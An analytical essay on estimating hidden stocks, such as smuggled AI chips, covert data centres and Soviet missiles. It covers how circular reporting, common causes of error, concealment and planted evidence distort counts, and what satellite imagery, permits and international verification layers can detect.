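Intelligence analysts call it circular reporting when one piece of information reaches them by several routes and so appears to confirm itself. A well-documented example is the claim that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger, which the American government used to argue for the 2003 invasion.

In October 2001 the CIA reported that Niger had agreed to send Iraq several tons of uranium. A second report in February 2002 gave more details, including what the CIA took to be the exact words of the agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* explains that both reports came from the same foreign intelligence service, widely reported to be Italy's. The second report therefore did not independently confirm the first.

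The Los Angeles Times' *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn't Die* traced seemingly independent intelligence reports to a single set of forged documents. A former Italian spy tried to sell the documents to Western intelligence agencies in 2001 and 2002. One American intelligence official called the affair "a classic case of circular reporting".

American intelligence agencies obtained the documents themselves in October 2002, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Niger Conclusions*. State Department analysts suspected that same month that they were fakes. The committee criticised the CIA for not examining them until much later. According to the Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*, the head of the IAEA told the UN Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the documents were forged. The CIA agreed four days later, and the invasion began the same month.

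Some of the mistakes were easy to find. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. *Niger Uranium, Some Background II* (2005) also says that the CIA withdrew its three original reports that April because the foreign service might have received fraudulent information. If all three were based on the forgeries, they provided no more evidence than a single report, however many governments had passed them on.

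### An official Chinese figure

A better check on ChinaTalk's supply count would use information that did not come from Nvidia's revenue, American prosecutors or the Western press. A ChinaTalk reader suggested one, citing a government speech that put China's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop here means 10¹⁵ operations per second. The speech was probably the one Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, gave on 23 March 2026. Trivium China's *Liu Liehong talks up China’s AI surge* (2026) covers Liu's speech.

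To convert this into H100e, one has to know which number format the officials used. Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, gives the same total from the administration's annual report and specifies 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 can perform 0.989 petaflops in that format and twice as many in 8-bit, so the two readings are

16-bit: 1.59 million ÷ 0.989 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

8-bit: 1.59 million ÷ 1.979 ≈ 800,000 H100e

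The 16-bit reading is about 11% below ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China, while the 8-bit reading would be less than half that estimate. The official report specifies 16-bit, so the 16-bit comparison is the right one if all the data centres followed that rule. Some may have reported the higher speeds that chips reach by skipping zeros, which would make the total in H100e smaller.

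This agreement is stronger evidence than the closer match between ChinaTalk's own two counts. The official figure presumably comes from Chinese data centres, so its errors should be largely unrelated to those of CNAS or Epoch AI, and converting it requires no guess like the 20%. The official figure also makes the top of ChinaTalk's ranges look unlikely. The high estimates for legal, smuggled and Chinese-made chips add up to 3 million H100e, and if they were right, the official count would have missed nearly half of those chips.

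The official figure is much less useful for estimating smuggling. It is about 240,000 H100e higher than ChinaTalk's count for China, which is about 1.36 million excluding smuggled chips. That difference is not a reliable estimate of smuggled chips, because ChinaTalk's interval for Chinese-made chips is 540,000 wide and the official count may include older or weaker chips that ChinaTalk leaves out. Owners of smuggled chips may also have chosen not to report them. The official figure can't test the estimate of rented chips, because those chips are in other countries.

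Several sources give the figure of 1.59 million petaflops, but they are probably repeating one count. Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) reports that a vice minister of industry announced it in January as 1,590 exaflops. *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (Liu, 2026) reports that a national survey of data resources then repeated it. Liu Liehong's administration used it in its annual report in June.

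That survey also gives a total of 21,100 trillion tokens for 2025, or about 58 trillion a day. Officials say daily use rose from about 1 trillion to 100 trillion during the year. With steady exponential growth, the average would have been only about 21 trillion a day. Either most of the growth came early in the year or the two figures count different things.

There is a similar puzzle in how fast official capacity has grown:

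| Date | Official capacity, million petaflops |
|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 0.79 |
| End of December 2025 | 1.59 |
| End of March 2026 | 1.88 |
| End of June 2026 | 2.19 |

The first figure comes from Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), the third from CGTN (2026) and the last from Xinhua's *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* (2026). The increase in the second half of 2025 is about 810,000 H100e, which is more than all the Huawei chips ChinaTalk counts for 2024 and 2025 together. Nvidia had largely stopped selling to China legally by then. Companies may have switched on many chips they had bought earlier, or officials may have started counting more data centres. The journalist Gu reported that in early 2025 the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur had forecast only 1.04 million petaflops for the year. IDC and Inspur can't have copied their forecast from the official figure, but it may have covered a different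 set of machines.

*我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025) reports that a new national platform could monitor 857,000 petaflops of computing capacity at the end of December 2025. That was just over half of the official total. By the end of March 2026, the platform covered 1.37 million of 1.88 million petaflops. For the rest, officials presumably rely on reports from operators or local governments, both of which may want to report impressive numbers.

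### How to look for dependence

To check whether estimates share data, an analyst can trace each important number back to whoever first recorded it, then remove one source at a time and recalculate. For the smuggling estimates, the obvious test is to remove the Supermicro case and see how far each estimate falls. This requires the original models, but it is feasible because ChinaTalk, CNAS and Epoch AI have all published code for theirs.

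**Do they share assumptions?** This is harder to check, because authors often don't realize they are making an assumption. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both rate Huawei's chips by their advertised speed, and the Chinese government probably does too. If the chips are much slower in practice, all three figures overstate the computing power China can use. A good demand count could reveal this, since it starts from work the chips have done.

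Two estimates are not independent if they rely on the same informants. Journalists rarely name smugglers, so readers have to compare the details of their reports. If two newspapers describe an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, they are probably describing the same deal. Reporters could compare the dates, cities and server models in their notes without identifying anyone.

**Did one estimator know the other's answer?** Epoch AI knew both earlier smuggling estimates when it published its own, and it thanks Zakaria, Grunewald and Fist for their feedback. Feedback helps catch mistakes, but someone who knows the expected answer may stop looking for errors once the result comes close to it. Zakaria and Corvino avoided this problem with each other, but both cite Epoch AI's world total of 20 million H100e, and anyone who knew that figure would have doubted a result of 15 million for China. Their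 test would have been stronger if Corvino had published the 20% before either of them calculated a total.

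## How concealment distorts the evidence

Most of the dependence described so far was accidental, as when ChinaTalk and Epoch AI relied on the same guess about what a dealer sells. But someone who hides a stock may create dependence on purpose, because one good precaution can mislead several sources at once. A common cause is a single fact or action that makes several sources wrong in the same direction. Common causes are most misleading when an analyst interprets a search that has found nothing.

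### What silence is worth

Suppose that five sources look for a hidden stock, and each would notice it half the time if it existed. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that all five miss it is the product of the separate chances:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃)(1 − d₄)(1 − d₅) = 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

They miss it about 3% of the time. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the holder has taken one precaution that blinds all five:

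chance of a miss = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 22%

Bayes' rule converts this into the probability that the stock exists. If the analyst began with a probability of 20%, then after silence from every source

probability = 0.2 × miss ÷ (0.2 × miss + 0.8)

The 0.8 appears because a search always finds nothing when nothing is hidden. The result is 0.8% with independent sources and about 5% with the common cause.

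| Sources | Miss, independent | Miss, common cause | Stock exists, independent | Stock exists, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 11% | 13% |
| 2 | 25% | 40% | 6% | 9% |
| 5 | 3% | 22% | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% | 4.8% |

Going from five sources to ten hardly changes the last column. Keeping five sources but halving the chance of the blinding precaution, from 20% to 10%, would lower the probability more, to about 3%. An analyst with money to spend should therefore look for a source that fails for different reasons from the others, even if it is mediocre.

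The starting probability also strongly affects the conclusion. Someone who began at 50% would still be at 18% after the same silence from five sources with a common cause. So two governments could agree on every detail of a search and still disagree about whether it had cleared a rival.

Adding sources also makes a false alarm more likely, by the same formula. If there is no stock and each of the five independent sources has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance that at least one does is 41%. Learning that at least one source has reported a stock therefore raises the probability that one exists from 20% to only 37%.

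This arithmetic applies only if somebody looked for evidence. Allen says there is no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia chip smuggling before October 2023, although his industry sources said large H100 smuggling operations were under way by early 2024. Few reporters were looking in 2023, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that smuggling was small before that October. A better reason to think so is that Chinese companies could still buy the H800 legally.

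A search is also more likely to find a large stock than a small one, so silence says more about size than about existence. These numbers are invented:

| Hidden site | Probability before the search | Chance that the search finds it | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | – | 83% |
| 1,000 H100e | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 10,000 H100e | 10% | 50% | 6% |
| 100,000 H100e | 10% | 95% | 0.6% |

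The chance that a hidden site exists falls only from 30% to 17%, but the expected hidden capacity falls from 11,100 H100e to about 1,300. This result is useful to someone worried about a very large secret training run, but not to someone who wants to know whether a treaty partner is cheating at all.

### What physical search can find

The chances in these examples have to come from somewhere. For data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten judged how well several methods work at different sizes, with and without an effort to hide the site:

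| Method | Concealment | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | None | works | works | fails | fails |
| Satellites | Active | partly | fails | fails | fails |
| Aircraft and drones | None | works | works | partly | fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Active | partly | fails | fails | fails |
| Electricity records | None | works | partly | partly | fails |
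| Electricity records | Active | partly | fails | fails | fails |

They conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100e, which draw about 10 megawatts (MW), are mostly detectable if nobody hides them. They think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. These are judgements, not measured rates, so they can't go directly into the formula.

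Larger data centres are harder to conceal, mainly because of their cooling equipment. A 10 MW site fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large water-cooled chillers or a row of cooling towers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a large array of cooling equipment beside such a small building would be unusual. Data centres of 1 MW typically use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. An installation with the computing power of 100 H100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and uses the sort of air-conditioning unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

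An odd building can still be hard to find. If 3% of a region's million small buildings looked odd, analysts would have 30,000 to examine, though few of those would have the tall ground-mounted towers that a 10 MW site needs.

Electricity records also make it hard to distinguish a hidden data centre from other customers. A data centre draws the same power day and night, but so do refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. Worldwide there are perhaps 335 to 1,325 ordinary data centres above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A hidden site drawing 0.1 MW would be one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

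Satellites, aircraft and electricity records are not very independent methods. Koopmanschap and Barten say that combining independent methods raises the chance of detection, but they also point out that aircraft, like satellites, show only the outside of a building. A building that looks ordinary in satellite images will probably look ordinary from an aircraft too. Electricity records fail for a different reason, but a state that is hiding a site may also control the utility.

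A satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 supports the 10 MW threshold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The smallest was labelled as a small university cluster.

Four sites are a small sample, and a classifier that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6% of the time. There were also no test sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be well below 10 MW. A perfect score above 10 MW doesn't prove that the classifier misses nothing there either. If it had recognised ten sites out of ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%, and with a hundred out of a hundred, as high as 3% (both at 95% confidence).

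Researchers have to test a classifier on data centres whose locations they already know, so the results are a poor guide to how well it would find disguised ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 H100e figure rests on a single analysis and that active concealment needs more study. They add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

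### Sizing a data centre from its cooling

Epoch AI has the most detailed public method for estimating how many chips a known data centre holds. It first finds candidate sites through news, company announcements, existing databases and satellite images. In the images, it looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory.

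The cooling equipment also indicates how much power the computers use, because nearly all of that power turns into heat. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Then

power of computing equipment = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

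total power of site = power of computing equipment × peak overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch AI assumes a peak overhead of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, satellite images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document states the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, and the industry's usual conversion gives

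144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 MW

This is close, and the model did about as well on another building with a known cooling capacity. Where Epoch AI had only another estimate to compare with, the model's answers were between 77% and 118% of that estimate. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on these reference cases, so errors will probably be larger at new sites. Epoch AI's own analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

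Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch also cannot use its model to estimate the capacity of Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

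Permits provide a second way to estimate a site's power capacity. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, which usually lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Many data centres have enough backup for the whole site, but the largest AI data centres increasingly do not, and plans can change after a company files them. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

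Estimates based on permits and on cooling equipment go wrong for different reasons, so their agreement is some evidence that they are right if the holder isn't concealing anything. To falsify both, a holder would have to lie in a legal filing and alter large machinery in plain view. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images with companies' public claims at two sites, Khazna's in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's in Memphis, and found inconsistencies. It concludes that announcements, timelines and permits should not be relied on alone.

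Estimating the number of chips from megawatts is less certain. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips inside a building. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that images can't show chips, but defends using them to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity.

Unless it knows the hardware, Epoch AI infers the chip type from its ledger of which company owns which chips. For servers based on Nvidia's Blackwell design, the computing equipment as a whole uses about 1.74 times as much power as the chips alone. If 100 MW of equipment runs B200s rated at 1,000 watts,

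100 million watts ÷ (1,000 × 1.74) ≈ 57,000 chips, or 144,000 H100e

With 700-watt H100s and the same overhead, the answer would be 82,000 H100e. Inferring the chip type from the ledger is most likely to go wrong for a smuggler's data centre, because the ledger does not record which smuggled chips went to which owner. The inference also makes the data-centre count partly dependent on the chip count. A total built up from buildings is a good check on how much electricity AI uses but a weaker one on how many chips exist.

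As chips improve, a site below a given detection limit in megawatts will also be able to hold more computing power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the site at 199,000 H100e and 237 MW of computing equipment in September 2026, and projects 904,000 H100e and 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028. That is an increase from 840 to about 2,300 H100e per megawatt. A 10 MW site would hold 8,400 H100e at the first density and 23,000 at the second, but would look much the same from above.

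Koopmanschap and Barten reported that the sites in Epoch AI's database held 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. If the world total is around 45 million H100 equivalents by then, as past growth would imply, the database still lacks about 24 million, with a range of 9 to 32 million. The central estimate is higher than the 17 million missing at the time of the 15% figure, even though the share covered has tripled.

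Most of the missing capacity is probably not hidden. The database concentrates on the United States and on sites that opened in 2024 or later, and Epoch AI says data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount.

Searching all of China with satellite images would be expensive. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so one set of images would cost about $144 million at the lowest price. The real cost would be higher because the model needs very detailed images to count fans. Searchers therefore start from tips and news reports, and what they find depends on who discloses information.

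### The cases that surface

A dealer who advertises is easier to find than one who supplies a single trusted customer. The cases that are discovered are therefore, on average, less well hidden than the rest, and they give a misleading picture of those that remain undiscovered.

Suppose that careless smugglers and careful ones have each moved 100,000 H100e. Investigators find 45% of the careless group's chips and 5% of the careful group's, or 50,000 in total. The true detection rate is 25%, and dividing by it would give the right answer of 200,000. But an analyst who studies how well investigators did against the smugglers they caught will mostly be studying careless ones. Weighting each group's rate by the chips found gives 41%, and

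50,000 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 122,000 H100e

This is 39% too low, because the careful smugglers are barely among the known cases.

Selection can also make an estimate too high. Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed failed to find 50,000 of 136,000 chips, or 37%. Megaspeed was already under suspicion, so applying 37% to every server customer in Southeast Asia would greatly overstate the number of missing chips. An audit of randomly chosen customers would avoid this bias, and even a small one might improve the estimate more than several further investigations of suspects.

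**Adaptation.** Detection rates also change once holders learn how others got caught. Allen says smuggling networks use increasingly sophisticated techniques to avoid detection. If investigators had found 30% of Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 10% of its median for 2025, which is three times as large, they would have found about 48,000 H100e each year. An analyst who assumed a constant detection rate of 25% would report 190,000 for both years and wrongly conclude that smuggling had stopped growing.

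More reporters and prosecutors work on chip smuggling now than in 2023, so a rise in cases may reflect more searching rather than more smuggling. The number of cases alone is not enough to tell which.

Black-market prices might help show whether new cases have become rare because chip smuggling has mostly stopped or because smugglers have become better at hiding, since avoiding investigators doesn't change what customers will pay. If smuggling had mostly stopped, the premium buyers pay on the black market should rise, unless they had found legal chips or lost interest. If smugglers had only become better at hiding, the premium should stay the same or fall.

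Adaptation also limits what an analyst can learn from past successes. The wartime estimates of German tanks worked partly because the Germans kept numbering their tanks in order. Once a method becomes public, it may work less well than it did when last tested, so an analyst should lower its assumed detection rate even if nobody has yet been caught evading it.

**Splitting a stock.** A holder may keep a stock in many small places, each below the size that searchers can reliably detect. Suppose that a search has a 95% chance of finding a single site of 100,000 H100e, but only a 10% chance of finding each of a hundred sites of 1,000. If the chances are independent, searchers will almost certainly find at least one of the small sites:

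1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.997%

If a stock contains a hundred concealed items and a search has a 10% chance of finding each one, it will find only about ten. An analyst who took those ten for the whole stock would underestimate it by a factor of ten. An analyst who knew the 10% rate could multiply by ten and get about the right total, with a standard error of around 30%.

Splitting a stock among small sites makes searchers less likely to find nothing, but it makes what they find a worse guide to the size of the whole stock. If all the small sites share one disguise and it works, however, searchers will find none of them. Surveyors who cover only sites above a certain size should state that cutoff, because their total is a lower bound.

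### Planted evidence

A holder can also add false evidence, such as the dummy servers that prosecutors allege were used in the Supermicro case. Outsiders can plant evidence too, as with the forged Niger documents. A holder can also benefit from exaggerating its stock, since a dealer who claims a large one attracts customers.

If sources are independent, each additional report makes a claim more credible. Suppose that each source reports a hidden site 60% of the time when it exists and 10% of the time when it doesn't, and that the probability was 20% to begin with. Now allow a 5% chance that somebody has planted a story that makes every source report the site, whether or not it exists:

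| Sources, all reporting the site | Probability that it exists, independent | With a 5% chance of planting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 2 | 90% | 62% |
| 3 | 98% | 56% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 38% |

In the last column, five matching reports are less convincing than two. Five real sources that each notice a site only 60% of the time would all report it just 8% of the time, so when all five do, a planted story becomes a serious rival explanation. But five sources are harder to deceive than two, so the 5% figure for deception should fall as the number of sources rises. Matching reports would then become less convincing more slowly as sources are added, and the decline might disappear.

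Even a small chance that reports share a common cause limits how much their agreement can prove. Similarly, when many sources find nothing, a small chance that one blinding precaution affected them all keeps the probability that a stock exists from falling below a certain level. In both cases, an analyst should ask how many people, records or machines the holder would have had to control. A forger needs to persuade only one person to pass on a document, but faking Nvidia's revenue would require the help of its accountants, auditors and customers.

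Successfully hidden stocks lower an estimate and faked stocks raise it, so an analyst cannot correct for concealment simply by raising every figure. Iraq before 2003 is the best-known case in which inspectors and governments had to consider both possibilities.

### Six layers of verification

Some researchers think that states could still check each other's AI development by building systems that fail in different ways. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 expert interviews and proposed six "largely independent" layers, each of which could verify compliance by itself if fully built:

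| Layer | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what the chip does | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Copy data passing between chips and compare it with declared uses | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Measure power use, for example, to check that declared work accounts for it | Probably need separate trusted computers |
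| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies between staff | Depend on how well accomplices can lie |
| National intelligence | Collects human, cyber and signals intelligence | Hard for third parties to check |

The plan uses satellite images and public information as less robust supplements. It covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it doesn't cover smaller ones.

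If six independent layers each missed half of all violations, together they would miss 1.6%. Among the hardware layers, however, network taps and power sensors can monitor only the equipment they are fitted to, and nobody can fit them to a data centre they don't know about. Features built into the chips might do better, provided that the hidden chips have them. The three layers based on people apply to hidden sites directly. If each of those missed half of all violations, together they would miss 12.5%.

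Even these three share weaknesses. Whistleblowing and interviews both depend on the same staff, so a small and loyal group could defeat both. If there is a 20% chance that a single cause disables all three, the miss rate rises to 30%. Evidence from chips does seem "largely independent" of evidence from people, but the phrase seems to overstate how independent whistleblowing and interviews are of each other.

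Size matters here as it does for satellites. If each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, then

20 people: 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

200 people: 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Fear of punishment would make everyone who knows about a concealed stock less likely to reveal it, so a large staff is less of a safeguard in a country where whistleblowers can expect prison.

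Baker and colleagues expect that parties could get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress, whereas the people-based layers need relatively little preparation. So the layers available now are the ones whose effectiveness is hardest to measure.

### Tracking chips

Another reply is that inspectors should spend less effort looking for buildings and more on following chips. Scher and Thiergart's 2025 catalogue of verification mechanisms includes inspecting factories, tracking production and registering chip locations, as well as searching for hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking loses less of its effectiveness than site searches do as smaller amounts of computing come to matter. A site of 100 H100e is nearly invisible to a satellite, but a tracked chip is as easy to follow in a small batch as in a large one.

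Tracking also changes what a failure to find something means. A hidden site may still exist after a search for buildings finds nothing. But if a register lists 1,000 chips for a company and the company can show only 900, the failure to find the other 100 is evidence. Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed worked this way, because Nvidia had import figures to compare with what it found.

If every new chip went into a monitored site, inspectors would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when an agreement began. Any chips they missed would matter less over time, because the world total would grow and the hidden chips would wear out. A million H100e is about 2% of a world total of 45 million but only 0.5% of 200 million.

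The approach depends on an accurate register. The register can't track chips that left the supply chain before it began, and inspectors must still check that the chips they are shown are real and match those listed. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that the theft of a few chips during transport would matter more if a violation required fewer of them. Their paper considers only whether verification is technically possible, not the legal and commercial obstacles, which may be harder to overcome for a register that both American and Chinese officials would have to trust.

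### The Plan A estimate

Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI chips jointly and inspect each other's data centres. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that both China's effort and America's enforcement are competent. It estimates that, under these assumptions, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

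In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's median for a covert project was about 1.5 million before allowing for detection. In the scenario's storyline, the project has about 500,000.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the project, explains the reasons for this confidence. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators could trace most of the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. According to the essay, investigators could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and China might hide the remaining 1.5%. That share is slightly above the top of the group's 80% interval, so it is better read as a pessimistic case than as the expected one.

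Epoch AI's median estimate of recently smuggled compute is 660,000 H100e, about 3.3% of the world total at the end of 2025. If the detection rate was 25%, the undetected part was about 2.5% of the world total, well above Plan A's range. The comparison is rough because American enforcement was weak in those years and the smugglers were supplying ordinary companies. But the United States would have to cut that 2.5% by almost half to reach even the top of Plan A's range.

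The existing smuggled chips would also make up a smaller share of the total by 2029. If all 660,000 H100e still worked and a government could collect them for one project, they would be 0.33% of the scenario's total, not counting any new diversion. That is close to 0.37%, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. Many of the chips would probably have failed by then.

The AI Futures Project says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the plan and that it remains substantially uncertain. It lists the subject as a priority for further research, which it thinks could improve the analysis considerably.

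It is unclear how long a covert project would stay hidden once it was running. The estimate of 0.1% to 1.4% is for the computing power China could divert at the start. The group thinks others would very likely detect a project of 500,000 H100e later on, but it is less sure of this than that better verification technology would settle the question by 2040.

That later period matters because, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a hidden project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Each year of searching then adds evidence, as another source would. If searchers had a 20% chance of finding the project each year, independently of earlier years, it would have about an 11% chance of staying hidden for ten years. If there were also a 20% chance that its precautions would defeat every search, that figure would rise to about 29%, and another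 ten years of searching would lower it only to about 21%.

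## Estimates that were later checked against the truth

Nobody can yet check the Plan A estimate against a real covert project, or Epoch AI's smuggling estimate against a full count of chips. Better counts of some older concealed stocks later became available through new technology, a war or a change of government. The wartime estimates of German tank output were close. The record for Soviet missiles, Iraqi weapons, South African uranium and Soviet warheads is more mixed.

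### Soviet missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence agencies responded that December with a joint estimate, CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They expected the Soviet Union to have up to 10 prototype ICBMs ready for use between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought it could have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first 10.

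The figure of 500 came from the agencies' arbitrary definition of a "substantial" missile force. They then judged how soon the Soviet Union could have that many. Because they believed Soviet leaders would try to reach that number as fast as possible, their estimate of what was possible became, in effect, a forecast. At that point they had seen four launches from the new test range, two of which had carried satellites.

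Later estimates counted launchers, because a missile is no threat without one. These successive figures for mid-1961 come mostly from a CIA history, *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975). The August 1960 figures are from CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
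| December 1957 | up to 500 missiles | same | same |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | low end | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | "a few" | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | same | about 50 |
| Actual number | 4 | | |

The actual number depends on what one counts. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) gives four launchers at one complex for this first type of missile. RussianSpaceWeb's *Site 43 for Soyuz rockets in Plesetsk* lists six, four at Plesetsk in northern Russia and two at the Tyuratam test site in Kazakhstan. Two of the Plesetsk launchers apparently came into service only in July 1961, so the total was probably four in mid-1961 and six by September. The range estimated in September, which allowed for launchers at the test site, was therefore still too high.

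Analysts had several kinds of evidence, including test flights they tracked, but no direct measure of deployment. In late 1958 a panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more tests by the following July, but by August 1959 there had been only 15. In *Interview with Howard Stoertz* (War and Peace in the Nuclear Age, 1986), Stoertz, who worked on the estimates at the CIA, recalls that the long pauses between tests and some failures convinced the agency there was no crash programme.

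Analysts also studied factories and speeches. The low end of the February 1960 range corresponds to the output of one plant and the high end to the output of two, although the agencies had no direct evidence of how fast any plant was working. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact.

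The search for launch sites suggested a smaller missile force. By April 1960 a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected locations and confirmed only the test range. It rated none of the others as probable and four as possible, including Plesetsk. CIA analysts also calculated that a force of 500 missiles could require as many as 500,000 construction workers, but found no trace of such an effort. The U-2 spy plane had not photographed large parts of the country, which could explain why no other sites had been confirmed, but the analysts had no similar explanation for the lack of evidence of the workers.

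The agencies combined all this by argument, without a formula. CIA's August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, set out three illustrative missile programmes, and each agency said which it found most realistic. In one of the estimate's 36 dissenting footnotes, the Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He was right, but the programme he preferred had 50 launchers in mid-1961, more than ten times the true number.

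Soviet leaders seem to have decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their first ICBM, the SS-6, and wait for a smaller missile, because the SS-6 was enormous and could not hold its fuel for long. All the agencies had assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy it in large numbers, and its continued testing seemed to support this. Because every agency made this mistake, averaging the three August 1960 figures, which gives 133, would not have corrected it.

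Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* adds that estimators leaned towards the worst plausible case, because an underestimate might bring disaster while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance. That can be a reasonable way to set an upper bound, but the CIA's director presented the programme he chose as a best guess, the "nearest approximation" of the real one. The Air Force's figures were usually the highest, and Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* points out that the worst exaggerations came from the service likely to benefit from them.

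Better evidence arrived from sources unlikely to fail together. In August 1960, an American satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. In early 1961, launches from the test range revealed two new types of missile. That spring, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, said the missile gap was a hoax.

By September the agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) allows eight launchers for each new complex. At that size, 140 launchers would have filled about 17 complexes. If each had a 50% chance of being in an area that analysts could see, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no more than one would have been

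18 × 0.5¹⁷ ≈ 0.014%, or about 1 in 7,000

Analysts had found only five confirmed or possible complexes, and perhaps only Plesetsk was in operation. This was strong evidence against the old figures, unless the Soviets had deliberately built where satellites could not see. Analysts could also use the photographs to check the earlier search on the ground. They had previously suspected three of the five places, but their list missed the other two and included many places with no missiles.

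The September forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125 launchers, and the actual number was 91. The Air Force forecast about 250. According to CIA's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), one of the Air Force's reasons for believing in a larger force was the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy. But a bluffing leader would have behaved in much the same way.

### Iraq's unaccounted-for weapons

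Satellites could rule out a large ICBM force because launch complexes are big and take years to build, but no photograph could show that Iraq had no nerve gas.

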